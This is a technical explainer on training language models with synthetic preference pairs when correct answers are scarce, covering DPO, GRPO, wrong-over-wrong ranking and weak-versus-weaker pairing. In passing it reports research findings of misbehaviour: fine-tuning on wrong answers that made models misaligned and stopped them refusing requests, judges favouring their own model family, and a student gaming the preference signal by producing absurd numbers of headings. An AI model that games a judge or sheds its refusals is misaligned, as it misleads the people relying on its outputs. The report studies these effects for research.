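# Training language models on hard tasks with synthetic preferences instead of gold labels

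## Why hard tasks run out of correct answers to train on

A large language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, by assigning probabilities to what could come next. Developers first pretrain the model on an enormous body of text, then post-train it to answer questions and solve problems. Post-training requires some signal of which answers are good. The most trustworthy signal is a gold label, which is a correct answer or preference from a source that the developers treat as the truth, such as an expert, a reference answer or a proof checker.

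Gold labels are plentiful for school arithmetic but scarce for legal briefs and research-level theorems, so developers increasingly train on synthetic preference pairs instead. Each pair consists of two answers to the same question, and a model or a rule, rather than a person, picks the better one. It is not obvious that this should work, since it doesn't require anyone to know the right answer.

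### Three kinds of scarcity

The mildest problem is expense. Experts can tell a good answer from a bad one, but there are few of them and their time is costly. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), a comparison of ways to grade legal work, 51 lawyers spent about 242 hours on their assessments, worth an estimated $48,500. Training can require far more judgments. The reinforcement learning stage of *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which trained a model for mathematics, had about 144,000 questions available and sampled 64 answers to each one it used. One full pass through the questions would produce about nine million answers to grade.

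Even expert labels are treated as correct only by convention. *ProMedical* (2026), a project on medical language models, had ten licensed physicians judge answers. When annotators disagreed about which answer was better, a third, senior physician decided.

On other tasks nobody knows the answer, so there is no expert to hire. An open mathematics problem, for example, has no reference answer to compare an attempt with. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model with results on 372 mathematics problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The company had given the model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). Another task that lacks correct answers is reasoning in low-resource languages, those with little written material,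 according to *Varying Shades of Wrong* (Yao, Ding and colleagues, 2024).

Finally, a supervisor may fail to recognise a correct answer or may accept a wrong one. Andrew Wiles presented his first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. Several mathematicians spent two months checking it intensively before one of them asked the question that exposed a critical gap, as Anthropic recounts in its 2026 article on formalising the theorem. On a smaller scale, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts from its release within a day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction on which the other two depended. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) expect reliable labels to become harder to obtain as models reach or pass human expertise in specialised fields.

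Hiring more senior experts doesn't always help either. *DeepFact* (2026), which had specialists verify AI-written research reports, recruited current PhD students because faculty members in its pilot audits were often less attentive to fine details.

Unrecognised errors are probably the most awkward of these problems for training, because a supervisor who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones still provides a label, and nothing in the data marks it as a guess. With an open problem, the developer at least knows that the label is missing.

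### Tasks with and without a cheap checker

How severe the shortage of correct answers is for a task depends largely on whether there is an easy way to check an answer that nobody knew beforehand. Software has unit tests, short programs that run a piece of code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Mathematics has formal proofs, which Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines as proofs checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. In practice a computer does the checking, often with the software Lean.

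In 2026 Anthropic's model Claude wrote a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the Lean language over 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines long, too long for a person to referee line by line, but nobody had to because Lean verifies each step.

Checking a proof in Lean can take a lot of computing power. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes running out of memory while compiling Anthropic's code, and succeeding only on a borrowed machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A more serious limit is that Lean verifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement is the one the mathematician meant. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's theorem that looks right but is trivially false, because Lean counts zero among the natural numbers and three zeros satisfy the equation. Of 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38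 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. Someone still has to read the statement, though that is usually far less work than reading the proof.

No program can check whether a legal brief is sound, so someone has to read each new one. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* read the texts and then either compared them with one another or scored them against a rubric, a written list of criteria.

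### How a label becomes a training signal

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest use of gold labels. Developers collect questions with good answers and adjust the student, the model in training, to make those answers more likely. This method needs a complete good answer for each question, so it is the first to fail when such answers run out.

To create a preference pair, a labeller compares two answers to a question $x$ and marks one as better. The preferred answer is usually written $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) observe in *Direct Preference Optimization* that people often find such relative judgments easier to supply than expert demonstrations.

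One way to use the pairs is to train a reward model, a separate network that gives each answer a numerical score $r(x, y)$. The standard assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, ties the scores to the chance that a labeller prefers one answer over the other:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Developers train the network to make the preferences in the data as probable as possible. They then use reinforcement learning to train the student to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty (the KL penalty) for drifting too far from a reference model, usually the student's own starting point. In this report, a judge is anything that scores or compares answers during training, such as a reward model or a suitably prompted language model.

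Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. It relies on a piece of algebra. If a student maximises reward minus the KL penalty, one can work backwards from its probabilities to the reward: the reward of an answer equals $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more probable the student makes it than the reference model does, plus a term that depends only on the question. In a comparison of two answers to the same question that extra term cancels. The student's own probabilities can therefore stand in for the scores, and training reduces to widening the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer:

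$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad s(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the frozen reference model, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the pairs in the data. $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. At the start the two models are identical, so $s$ is zero for both answers and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If the student then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss at $\beta = 0.1$ falls to about 0.63. Each update raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with most weight on the pairs the student currently ranks in the wrong order.

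The loss requires only a ranking of two answers and has no term for correctness, so both answers can be wrong, as in the wrong-over-wrong pairs that Yao and colleagues study.

In reinforcement learning, the student writes its own answers during training and receives a reward for each. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) checks each answer with a program or against a reference answer, and the reward is typically 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Much of language models' recent progress in mathematics and coding came from RLVR.

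A raw reward says little by itself, since a 1 on an easy question means less than a 1 on a hard question. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, handles this by comparing each answer with the student's other answers to the same question. The student writes a group of $G$ answers. The advantage of answer $i$, which sets how strongly training reinforces or discourages it, is its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

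$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If eight of 16 answers are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one gets −1. If only one is correct, it gets about +3.9 and each of the others gets about −0.26. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) notes that under this formula, a correct answer's advantage grows without limit as the solve rate approaches zero. This helps when the rare success is real, but a wrong answer that the checker passes by mistake gets the same weight.

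### When every answer in the group fails

Now suppose that all 16 answers are wrong. Every reward is 0 and so is the average, so every advantage is zero. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The reward therefore contributes nothing to the update, and the student learns nothing about the problem from its 16 attempts. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), a report on training models for operations research, points out that the KL penalty stays active, but it can only pull the student back toward the reference model.

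If the student solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent try, a group of $G$ answers contains no correct one with probability $(1-p)^G$. With a 1% solve rate and 16 samples, this probability is $0.99^{16}$, or about 85%.

| Solve rate | Groups of 16 with no correct answer | Groups of 64 with no correct answer | Answers written per useful group of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 0.1% | 20 |
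| 1% | 85% | 53% | 108 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 94% | about 1,000 |

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) derives that when the solve rate $p$ is small, a group of $G$ samples has roughly a $G \times p$ chance of being useful. A problem with one tenth the solve rate therefore needs about ten times as much computing for each useful update. Larger groups help, but at a 0.1% solve rate it takes nearly 700 samples to have an even chance of at least one success, and at a solve rate of zero no number of samples is enough.

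In *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, Zhu and Han (2026) tested whether practice on easier problems gradually brings hard ones within reach. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on 2,000 competition problems, including 147 that it had failed in all 64 tries. After 1,200 steps of GRPO on the full set, the model still failed more than 75% of those 147 in all eight tries. Practice on the easier problems helped with some of the hard ones, but the gains levelled off after 300 to 400 steps.

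Many researchers remove such problems. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, kept only questions that a model solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts. Their smaller models solved none of a set of graph puzzles, so they had to use larger ones. The filter makes sense for an experiment, but it removes the problems that mark the limit of what the model can do.

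Problems that are too easy remove the training signal more often than problems that are too hard. When every answer in a group is correct, each has zero advantage, just as when every answer is wrong. In *MagicBeanStalk*, Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-120b try about 78,000 public mathematics problems eight times each. Only 12.2% of the problems produced a mixture of right and wrong answers. The model never solved 6.3% and solved the other 81.5% every time. Most public mathematics data is now too easy for a strong model, which pushes developers toward harder questions and the scarcity described above. A problem may also go unsolved because the model reached its length limit. On a harder subset, raising that limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens cut the share of unsolved problems from 33.1% to 10.6%.

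Hints can help a student model produce correct answers to some hard problems. When Zhu and Han showed the student the first quarter of a stronger model's reasoning, the share of the 147 problems it solved at least once in eight tries rose from 2.2% to 34.0%. But this method needs a stronger model that can already solve the problem (theirs failed on 11 of the 147) and a reference answer to check the result, so it does little for problems that nobody has solved.

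A finer reward is more promising when every answer in a group fails. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* grades failures by severity, which restores the training signal whenever some failures in the group are worse than others. Training needs a difference between answers, so when gold labels can't provide one, it has to come from another source.

### From human preferences to AI preferences

At first, people supplied the preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), labellers compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains against that reward model. In 2022, Anthropic's Constitutional AI had a language model judge which answers were less harmful, using written principles. A 2023 paper by Lee and colleagues at Google on reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) applied AI preferences to tasks such as summarisation. Rafailov and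 colleagues describe how the human contribution to such labels could shrink to a text rubric. In this early work the AI mostly saved labour, because a person who read the two summaries could usually have chosen between them and could check the model's choice, whereas nobody can check it on the hardest tasks.

A developer in that position has four substitutes for the answer key. A judge model can rank wrong answers by how wrong they are. The developer can pair answers from a weak model with answers from an even weaker one and assume the first model's are better. A model less able than the student, called a weak supervisor, can write the student's training labels. Or the student can answer the same question many times and be rewarded for answers that match its most frequent one.

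## Ranking wrong answers by how wrong they are

When every answer to a question is wrong, some are usually closer to right than others. If the shortest route through a network has length 5, a route of length 8 is a better attempt than one of length 11. Yao and colleagues tested whether a language model can spot such differences without an answer key, and whether training on them improves a student model.

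To simulate having only wrong answers, the researchers started with questions whose answers they knew. A model answered each question ten times, and the researchers deleted the correct answers. They then formed every possible pair from the rest and had a judge pick the less wrong answer in each pair, dropping ties. Finally, they drew 4,000 of these pairs and used them to train Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, with DPO.

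Checking the judge requires a measure of how wrong each answer is, called a proxy. In Knowledge Crosswords, a model fills three blanks with names that satisfy a list of facts, and the proxy is the share of blanks it gets right. For short biographies, the proxy is the share of factual claims that Wikipedia passages support. For commonsense questions from the COM² dataset, it is a plausibility score from another model, so the judge is checked against model output rather than ground truth. The fourth task is finding the shortest path through a network.

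### One question, several wrong paths

One of the paper's networks has six nodes, numbered 0 to 5, and the task is to get from node 0 to node 4 as cheaply as possible. These are the connections and their costs:

| From | To (cost) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (3), 2 (2), 3 (1), 5 (4) |
| 4 | 1 (4), 2 (3), 3 (3), 5 (2) |
| 1 | 2 (4), 5 (1) |
| 3 | 2 (1), 5 (2) |

The best route is 0→3→4, which costs 4. The most expensive route that visits no node twice is 0→5→3→2→1→4, at 15. The proxy places an answer of cost $w_a$ between these extremes:

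$$p(a) = 1 - \frac{|w_a - w_{\text{best}}|}{w_{\text{worst}} - w_{\text{best}}} = 1 - \frac{|w_a - 4|}{11}$$

Suppose a model answers ten times, with the following results (the counts are invented for illustration):

| Route | Cost | Times given | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0→3→4 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 (deleted) |
| 0→3→2→4 | 5 | 2 | 0.91 |
| 0→2→3→4 | 6 | 4 | 0.82 |
| 0→1→4 | 7 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 0→1→2→4 | 10 | 1 | 0.45 |

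The eight wrong answers make 28 pairs. Seven of those compare a route with itself, which leaves 21 to rank.

### Four ways to rank without a key

The cheapest method is to count. If a model gives $m$ answers $a_1,\dots,a_m$, the frequency of an answer $a$ is

$$\mathrm{freq}(a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}[a_j = a]$$

and the more frequent answer of a pair wins. In the example, the route that costs 6 beats the one that costs 5, because the model gave it four times and the better route only twice. That puts eight pairs in the wrong order. Twelve come out right and one is a tie, so counting is right on 60% of the pairs it decides. It also needs answers that can match exactly, so it doesn't work for biographies.

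A second method uses the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. The negative log-likelihood is

$$\mathrm{NLL}(a \mid q) = -\sum_{t \in a}\log p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$, and the answer with the lower value wins. Each extra token adds to the sum, so the formula tends to favour short answers. It also requires access to the model's probabilities, which commercial providers often restrict.

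The other two methods prompt a language model to act as judge. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads both answers, reasons briefly and names the better one. Language models are sensitive to which answer comes first, so Yao and colleagues asked twice, with the order flipped the second time. Let $PC(a_1, a_2)$ be 1 if the judge prefers $a_1$ when it comes first, and −1 if it prefers $a_2$. The combined verdict is

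$$f(a_1, a_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[PC(a_1, a_2) - PC(a_2, a_1)\big]$$

If the judge picks $a_1$ both times, the result is ½(1 + 1) = 1. If it picks whichever answer comes first, the result is ½(1 − 1) = 0, and the pair is dropped as a tie.

In scoring, the judge grades each answer's correctness from 0 to 5, seeing five answers at a time, and the higher grade wins. A margin filter then discards pairs whose grades are close:

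$$f(a_1, a_2) = \mathrm{sgn}(s_1 - s_2)\cdot \mathbb{1}\big[\,|s_1 - s_2| > M\,\big]$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two grades, and $M$ is set to keep only the widest 50% or the widest 10% of gaps. This margin filter makes the labels more accurate but removes the finer distinctions. Suppose the judge gives the four wrong routes grades of 4, 4, 3 and 1, from lowest cost to highest. With $M = 2$, the filter keeps only the six pairs in which the route costing 10 loses to one costing 5 or 6. All six labels are correct, but the student never learns that a route costing 5 is better than one costing 6.

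### How often the judges were right

A judge's accuracy is the share of pairs on which it agrees with the proxy, so a coin toss would score 0.5. Yao and colleagues report an average of 0.553 over all the methods and judges in their main comparison. The overall figures for the judge-based methods were:

| Method | Llama-3-8B as judge | GPT-3.5 as judge | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, one order | 0.496 | 0.494 | 0.562 |
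| Pairwise, both orders agree | 0.533 | 0.536 | 0.624 |
| Scores, widest 50% of gaps | 0.546 | 0.547 | 0.641 |
| Scores, widest 10% of gaps | 0.558 | 0.590 | 0.709 |

Counting reached 0.566 with the widest 10% of gaps, about as good as the two weaker judges. Preferring the longer answer did slightly worse than chance.

GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, was clearly the best judge, though much of its accuracy came from filtering. Without a margin filter, its scores matched the proxy only 39% of the time, because it often gave the same grade to two answers when one was more wrong than the other, and ties counted as misses.

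The order-flip check raised accuracy by about 9% in relative terms, but it removed a lot of data. GPT-4o gave the same verdict in both orders for 60% of pairs, Llama-3-8B for 29% and GPT-3.5 for 13%. Random guessing would give the same verdict half the time, so the two weaker models were mostly choosing by position. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgments from four families of open models and found that 55.4% of verdicts still reversed when the answers were swapped.

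Judgments that survive such a check can be fairly trustworthy. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), models compared text passages for relevance, and even the weakest judge was right more than 85% of the time when it expressed a clear preference. Ties became more common as the passages came closer in quality. But the judges' confidence barely differed between right and wrong verdicts, so a developer can't rely on confidence to filter out the wrong ones.

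How hard it is to compare two wrong answers depends on how wrong they both are, as well as on the difference between them. In Knowledge Crosswords, among the 10% of pairs with the widest score gaps, GPT-4o scored the better answer higher 87% of the time when one answer had two correct blanks and the other had one, but only 53% of the time when one had a single correct blank and the other had none. GPT-4o could recognise an answer that was nearly right but could barely rank the worse ones, which is discouraging for tasks so hard that all the answers are bad.

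A further test on harder problems supports the same conclusion. On a wider set of graph problems and on chess puzzles, the accuracy of GPT-4o's scores with the strictest filter fell from 0.709 to 0.541. Pairwise comparison with the order-flip check was slightly more accurate, at 0.568.

GPT-4o was also much worse at judging its own answers than those of the other two models. Its accuracy was about 20% lower in relative terms, for both scoring and pairwise comparison. Its mistakes don't seem to be inherently harder to rank, since Llama-3-8B, a far weaker model, reached 0.649 on them, and using Google's Gemini models as judges largely removed the problem. A model judging its own answers probably repeats the misconception that produced the error. The evidence is thin, though, because GPT-4o made so few mistakes on Knowledge Crosswords that the strictest filter seems to have left only about ten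 pairs.

Self-judging has another drawback when a pair combines answers from different models. Awuni and colleagues held answer quality fixed and found that judges favoured their own model family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. So when possible, the judge should come from a different family than the models that wrote the answers.

Judges have improved since 2024. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 96.5% across 60 judge designs, but those judges classified answers rather than ranking wrong ones. Switching the judge model changed accuracy by 1.2 points on average but by 12.7 points on ambiguous items, and comparisons between two wrong answers are likely to be ambiguous. In *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), two OpenAI models rated how wrong 350 mathematics answers were, and their rankings correlated at 0.90. Those answers came from a model told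 to make its solutions progressively worse, so they probably differed more in wrongness than ordinary mistakes do. Two models from one company may also make the same errors in judgment.

### What the student learned

Yao and colleagues measured three things after training: the average proxy score of the answers that were still wrong, the share of answers that were correct, and calibration error, the gap between the model's confidence and its actual accuracy. All the judge's labels came from GPT-4o. For comparison, they also trained on "oracle" labels taken directly from the proxy. The wrong answers came either from Llama-3-8B alone or from Llama-3-8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o together. Average improvements across the four tasks, calculated from the paper's results, were:

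| Labels | Answers from | Proxy score | Accuracy | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, both orders | Llama | 0.054 | 0.041 | 0.094 |
| Scores, widest 50% | Llama | 0.064 | 0.028 | 0.023 |
| Scores, widest 10% | Llama | 0.090 | 0.060 | 0.010 |
| Oracle | Llama | 0.085 | 0.041 | 0.034 |
| Pairwise, both orders | three models | 0.074 | 0.037 | 0.048 |
| Scores, widest 50% | three models | 0.061 | 0.038 | 0.041 |
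| Scores, widest 10% | three models | 0.084 | 0.070 | 0.023 |
| Oracle | three models | 0.082 | 0.049 | 0.079 |

Overall, training only on wrong answers raised the proxy score by 0.074, accuracy by 0.045 (4.5 percentage points) and calibration by 0.044. The researchers attribute the gain in accuracy to a shift of the whole distribution of answers toward the less wrong end, which makes some nearly right answers right. On the network above, the model gave the route with a total weight of 6 before training. The paper's examples from after training include one answer with a total weight of 5 and another that finds the best route.

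The gains varied widely by task. With the best setup for accuracy (GPT-4o's scores, widest 10%, answers from three models), correct shortest paths rose from 14.2% to 30.3%, and biographies that passed the accuracy threshold rose from 2.7% to 12.9%. Those two tasks made up over 90% of that setup's gain. Knowledge Crosswords and the commonsense questions, both multiple-choice, gained about one point each, perhaps because having only a few options leaves little room for an answer to become slightly less wrong.

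Calibration improved most with pairwise labels and least with the strictest margin filter. This fits the example above, in which the filter removed all the close pairs. Calibration gains also seem to depend on how the pairs are built. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), DPO worsened Qwen3-4B's calibration. The rejected answers were random wrong labels or empty text, and a model can't learn much about degrees of wrongness from those.

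Correct answers still help much more where they exist. On the three tasks with a definite answer, the best set of right-over-wrong pairs, in which a correct answer beats a wrong one, raised accuracy by 0.134. The best wrong-over-wrong setup for each of those tasks raised it by about 0.074. The difference was largest on Knowledge Crosswords, where accuracy rose from 55.5% to 80.5% with right-over-wrong pairs but never exceeded 62.7% with only wrong-over-wrong pairs.

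The shortest-path task is an exception. When all the answers came from Llama-3-8B, training on right-over-wrong pairs barely raised accuracy (from 14.2% to 15.3%), whereas wrong-over-wrong pairs raised it to 29.2%. Perhaps a model that is right one time in seven produces too few right answers for a varied training set. If so, wrong-over-wrong pairs are most useful on tasks where right answers are scarce, but this evidence comes from one task with 38 test questions.

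### Does it matter whether the labels are accurate?

Across the 32 combinations of task, label source and answer source, label accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the student's gains in accuracy (0.002) and calibration (−0.013), and weakly correlated with its gain in proxy score (0.260). The oracle labels, which agree with the proxy by definition, produced smaller accuracy gains than GPT-4o's most strictly filtered scores, whichever models supplied the answers.

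The data are too weak to support Yao and colleagues' conclusion that the method is not sensitive to label accuracy. With 32 points, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.35 to 0.35, and these points are not independent. The calculation also pools tasks that differ greatly in how much they can improve. Within the biography task, more accurate labels clearly went with larger gains.

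The label sources differ in which pairs they select as well as in accuracy. The strict filter keeps only pairs that GPT-4o rates far apart, whereas the oracle accepts any difference in the proxy. The oracle may have done worse because its pairs had narrower quality gaps, even though every label was correct according to the proxy. The proxy is also an imperfect measure of how wrong an answer is. For instance, it ignores the reasoning in a shortest-path answer, so a judge that reads the reasoning could supply a more useful label while disagreeing with the proxy.

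In a parallel case with human labels, *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) compared automatic scores with human preferences on about 5,200 pairs and found 68% agreement. On the pairs where the two disagreed, training on the automatic labels produced the better model. Agreement with a reference is evidently a poor guide to how useful a label is for training. Errors may still do harm, depending largely on whether they are random or systematic.

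### Hidden gold labels and a stronger judge

Wrong-over-wrong training is meant for tasks without gold labels, but the experiment used gold labels in several places, most obviously to delete correct answers. A developer without gold labels couldn't do that, and probably wouldn't want to, since a correct answer that the judge ranks first makes an excellent training pair. Deleting correct answers makes the experiment harder than real use because it removes those pairs, but also easier because the judge can't rank a wrong answer above a correct one.

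The researchers also searched over learning rates, schedules, weight decay and training length for each main experiment, using a validation set drawn from the same answered questions. This tuning matters because the training was fragile. When they tried four alternatives to DPO on shortest paths without it, SimPO collapsed in all six setups, IPO collapsed in four, and the other two left the student worse than it started. A developer with no gold labels would struggle to tell a good run from a collapsed one.

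Perhaps the biggest mismatch between the experiment and its purpose is that the judge, GPT-4o, was far more capable than Llama-3-8B. GPT-4o could solve many of the questions itself, so its rankings may have passed on knowledge of the right answers. No stronger judge exists for a model at the frontier. Llama-3-8B's own rankings were much less accurate, and the researchers didn't train on them.

The evidence is also statistically weak. Each task had about 62 test questions (38 for shortest paths), and the researchers used a single random seed. If a model's ten answers to the same question tend to agree, an accuracy of 60% on 62 questions has a standard error of up to six points. Comparing two models on the same questions reduces the noise, but a difference of two or three points between labelling methods is still very weak evidence that one is better.

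The method did not meaningfully improve accuracy on MedMCQA (medical exam questions) or SciBench (college-level science problems), the two datasets that most resemble its intended use because they have no obvious proxy for wrongness. After training, accuracy went from 56.6% to between 54.8% and 56.5% on MedMCQA, and from 10.5% to between 6.8% and 10.8% on SciBench. The method may work only where answers differ in measurable degrees, and those tend to be tasks where someone could write a partial-credit rule instead. Transfer was also weak. Student models trained on shortest paths or commonsense questions gave answers that were less wrong on related tasks, but their accuracy rose by only 0.002.

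### Later tests

*Decomposing the Delta* (2026) is the closest thing to a replication. It sampled mathematics answers from Nemotron-4B and used DPO to train the larger Nemotron-8B on each possible combination: right over wrong, right over right, wrong over wrong, and wrong over right. Training on wrong-over-wrong pairs improved the model, which supports the original finding with newer models and a different subject. The best and worst combinations differed by only about a point.

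The wrong-over-right pairs also helped, even though they teach the student to prefer mistakes. Some of the benefit must come from something other than correctness, such as clearer structure or a better format. This casts doubt on the earlier results too, because Yao and colleagues compared their students with the untrained model and not with a student trained on randomly ordered pairs. It's hard to tell how much of the 4.5-point gain came from ranking answers by how wrong they are. A random-order control would be easy to add, and anyone repeating the experiment should include one.

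Other researchers have applied the idea to reinforcement learning, where it could let models learn from groups in which every answer is wrong. In *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025), nearly 45% of groups of 16 contained no correct answer early in training, and about 35% still had none at the end. The paper proposes weighting wrong answers differently according to the model's confidence in them. *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization* (2025) instead has a judge find the first wrong step in each solution, so a solution that goes wrong at step four can get a higher reward than one that goes wrong at step two. This defines "less wrong" more concretely than an overall grade does. However, the judge checks the steps against reference solutions, so the method makes better use of gold labels but doesn't replace them.

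*CoRPO* (2025) raises the main objection to ranking wrong answers, which is that a wrong answer should never receive a positive training signal. Under GRPO it easily can, because an answer's advantage depends only on how it compares with its group. Suppose four answers all fail and a judge gives them rewards of −0.9, −0.9, −0.9 and −0.3. The average is −0.75, and the last answer gets an advantage of about +1.7. A single correct answer among three wrong ones would get the same advantage under 0-or-1 rewards. The student is therefore trained towards the least bad answer as if it were right, and becomes more likely to repeat the mistake. DPO on wrong-over-wrong pairs has the same weakness, since each update raises the probability of a wrong answer.

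This is a bigger problem when the less wrong answer isn't a step towards the right one. In the network example, 0→3→2→4 starts with the same move as the best route, so reinforcing it is probably useful. The route 0→2→4 also costs 5 and gets the same proxy score, but a student that settles on it improves its score without learning any of the connections in the best route.

Training the model to make the worse answer less likely also has a drawback. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) shows that penalising a wrong answer can also make correct answers less likely when the two have similar tokens. Failed solutions to hard problems often contain several good steps, and a penalty on the whole text penalises those steps too.

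Rewarding wrong answers may make a model less safe. *Knowingly Wrong* reports that fine-tuning on wrong answers made models misaligned, and that the effect grew as the answers became more wrong. Qwen2.5-7B stopped refusing requests even at the lowest level of wrongness. Those models trained on answers that contradicted their own beliefs, so the result may not carry over to honest mistakes. But it is at least a reason to test a student's general behaviour after this kind of training, not just its accuracy.

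### Best against worst of many samples

Pairs of answers are easier to label when the gap in quality is wide, so a developer can choose answers that are far apart instead of filtering pairs afterwards. In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) sampled 64 answers to each question and kept only the best and the worst according to an existing preference model. Comparing every pair would take about 2,000 comparisons per question, so they ran a tournament. They then added the new pairs to the original preference data and trained a reward model on the mixture.

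They also proved a guarantee. Let $P_\theta(y \succ y')$ be the preference model's estimate of the chance that $y$ is better than $y'$, let $P^*$ be the true chance, and suppose the two never differ by more than $\varepsilon$. With enough samples, the chosen pair $(y_+, y_-)$ has the highest estimate of any pair. So for every other pair $(y, y')$:

$$P^*(y_+ \succ y_-) \;\ge\; P_\theta(y_+ \succ y_-) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; P_\theta(y \succ y') - \varepsilon \;\ge\; P^*(y \succ y') - 2\varepsilon$$

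If the model can produce some pair whose true order is almost certain, the right-hand side approaches $1 - 2\varepsilon$. A preference model that is never off by more than 0.1 would then label at least 80% of the chosen pairs correctly.

Both assumptions are difficult to satisfy on hard tasks. If all 64 answers are about equally bad, we can't be certain of the order of any pair. The judge's error also has to stay below $\varepsilon$ for every answer, including strange ones, but picking the highest- and lowest-scored answers from a large sample tends to select those the judge scores wrongly. Pace and colleagues saw no sign of this with up to 64 samples, but the risk grows as training optimizes harder against a judge.

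In their experiments, whether the method helped or hurt depended on the number of samples. With two samples per question, the preference model had to label every pair, including close calls, and the resulting reward model was worse than the original. With 64, reward-model accuracy rose by up to 2.3 points, compared with about one point from doubling the amount of human data. Discarding the pairs labeled with the least confidence helped further. Part of the gain probably came from using answers the student had written itself, since most of the human data came from other sources.

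The method relies on a judge that already works. Gains were smaller wherever the starting preference model was less accurate. The tasks were also limited to summaries and chat replies, which ordinary people can assess. On a task where the judge is barely better than chance, sampling more answers won't reliably identify the best and worst. A developer can still create a quality gap without a judge by taking the two answers from models of different sizes.

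## Pairing a weak model's answers with a weaker model's

A researcher can give the same question to two models from the same family, one with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and one with 1.5 billion, and label the larger model's answer as better without reading either. Some of these labels will be wrong, since the smaller model sometimes does better. But larger models in a family are usually more capable, so the labels should be right more often than wrong.

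Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, named this approach after the quality gap, or delta, between the two answers. They proposed that training on this gap can improve a student model even when the student can already write a better answer than either one. They first saw the effect in UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs that GPT-4 had ranked. They removed all answers written by models about as capable as Llama-3.2-3B or better, then trained Llama-3.2-3B on the remaining pairs. Training it to imitate the preferred answers lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 54.0, while training it on the pairs with DPO raised the average from 57.8 to 59.0.

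### Three headings over two

For a cleaner test, Geng and colleagues picked a "quality" they could count, the number of bold headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B wrote 5.9 headings per answer when asked to include some. The researchers then trained it on answers with only two or three.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitating answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
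| Imitating answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |

Imitation lowered the student's count towards that of the examples, but DPO on the pairs raised it far above that level. The last two rows show that the order within each pair caused the increase, since DPO on equal or reversed pairs raised the count little or not at all.

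The result also shows a risk, because the student was trained on answers with at most three headings and ended up writing 81. In one example from the paper, it went from 5 headings to 89, mostly by turning each word into its own heading.

A short calculation shows why nothing stops it at three. Suppose one model writes every preferred answer, with probabilities $p_C(y)$, and another writes every rejected answer, with probabilities $p_R(y)$. As Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, point out, the reward that best explains the labels is then $\log\,(p_C(y)/p_R(y))$. DPO sets the student's reward to $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, so full training would lead to

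$$\pi_\theta(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

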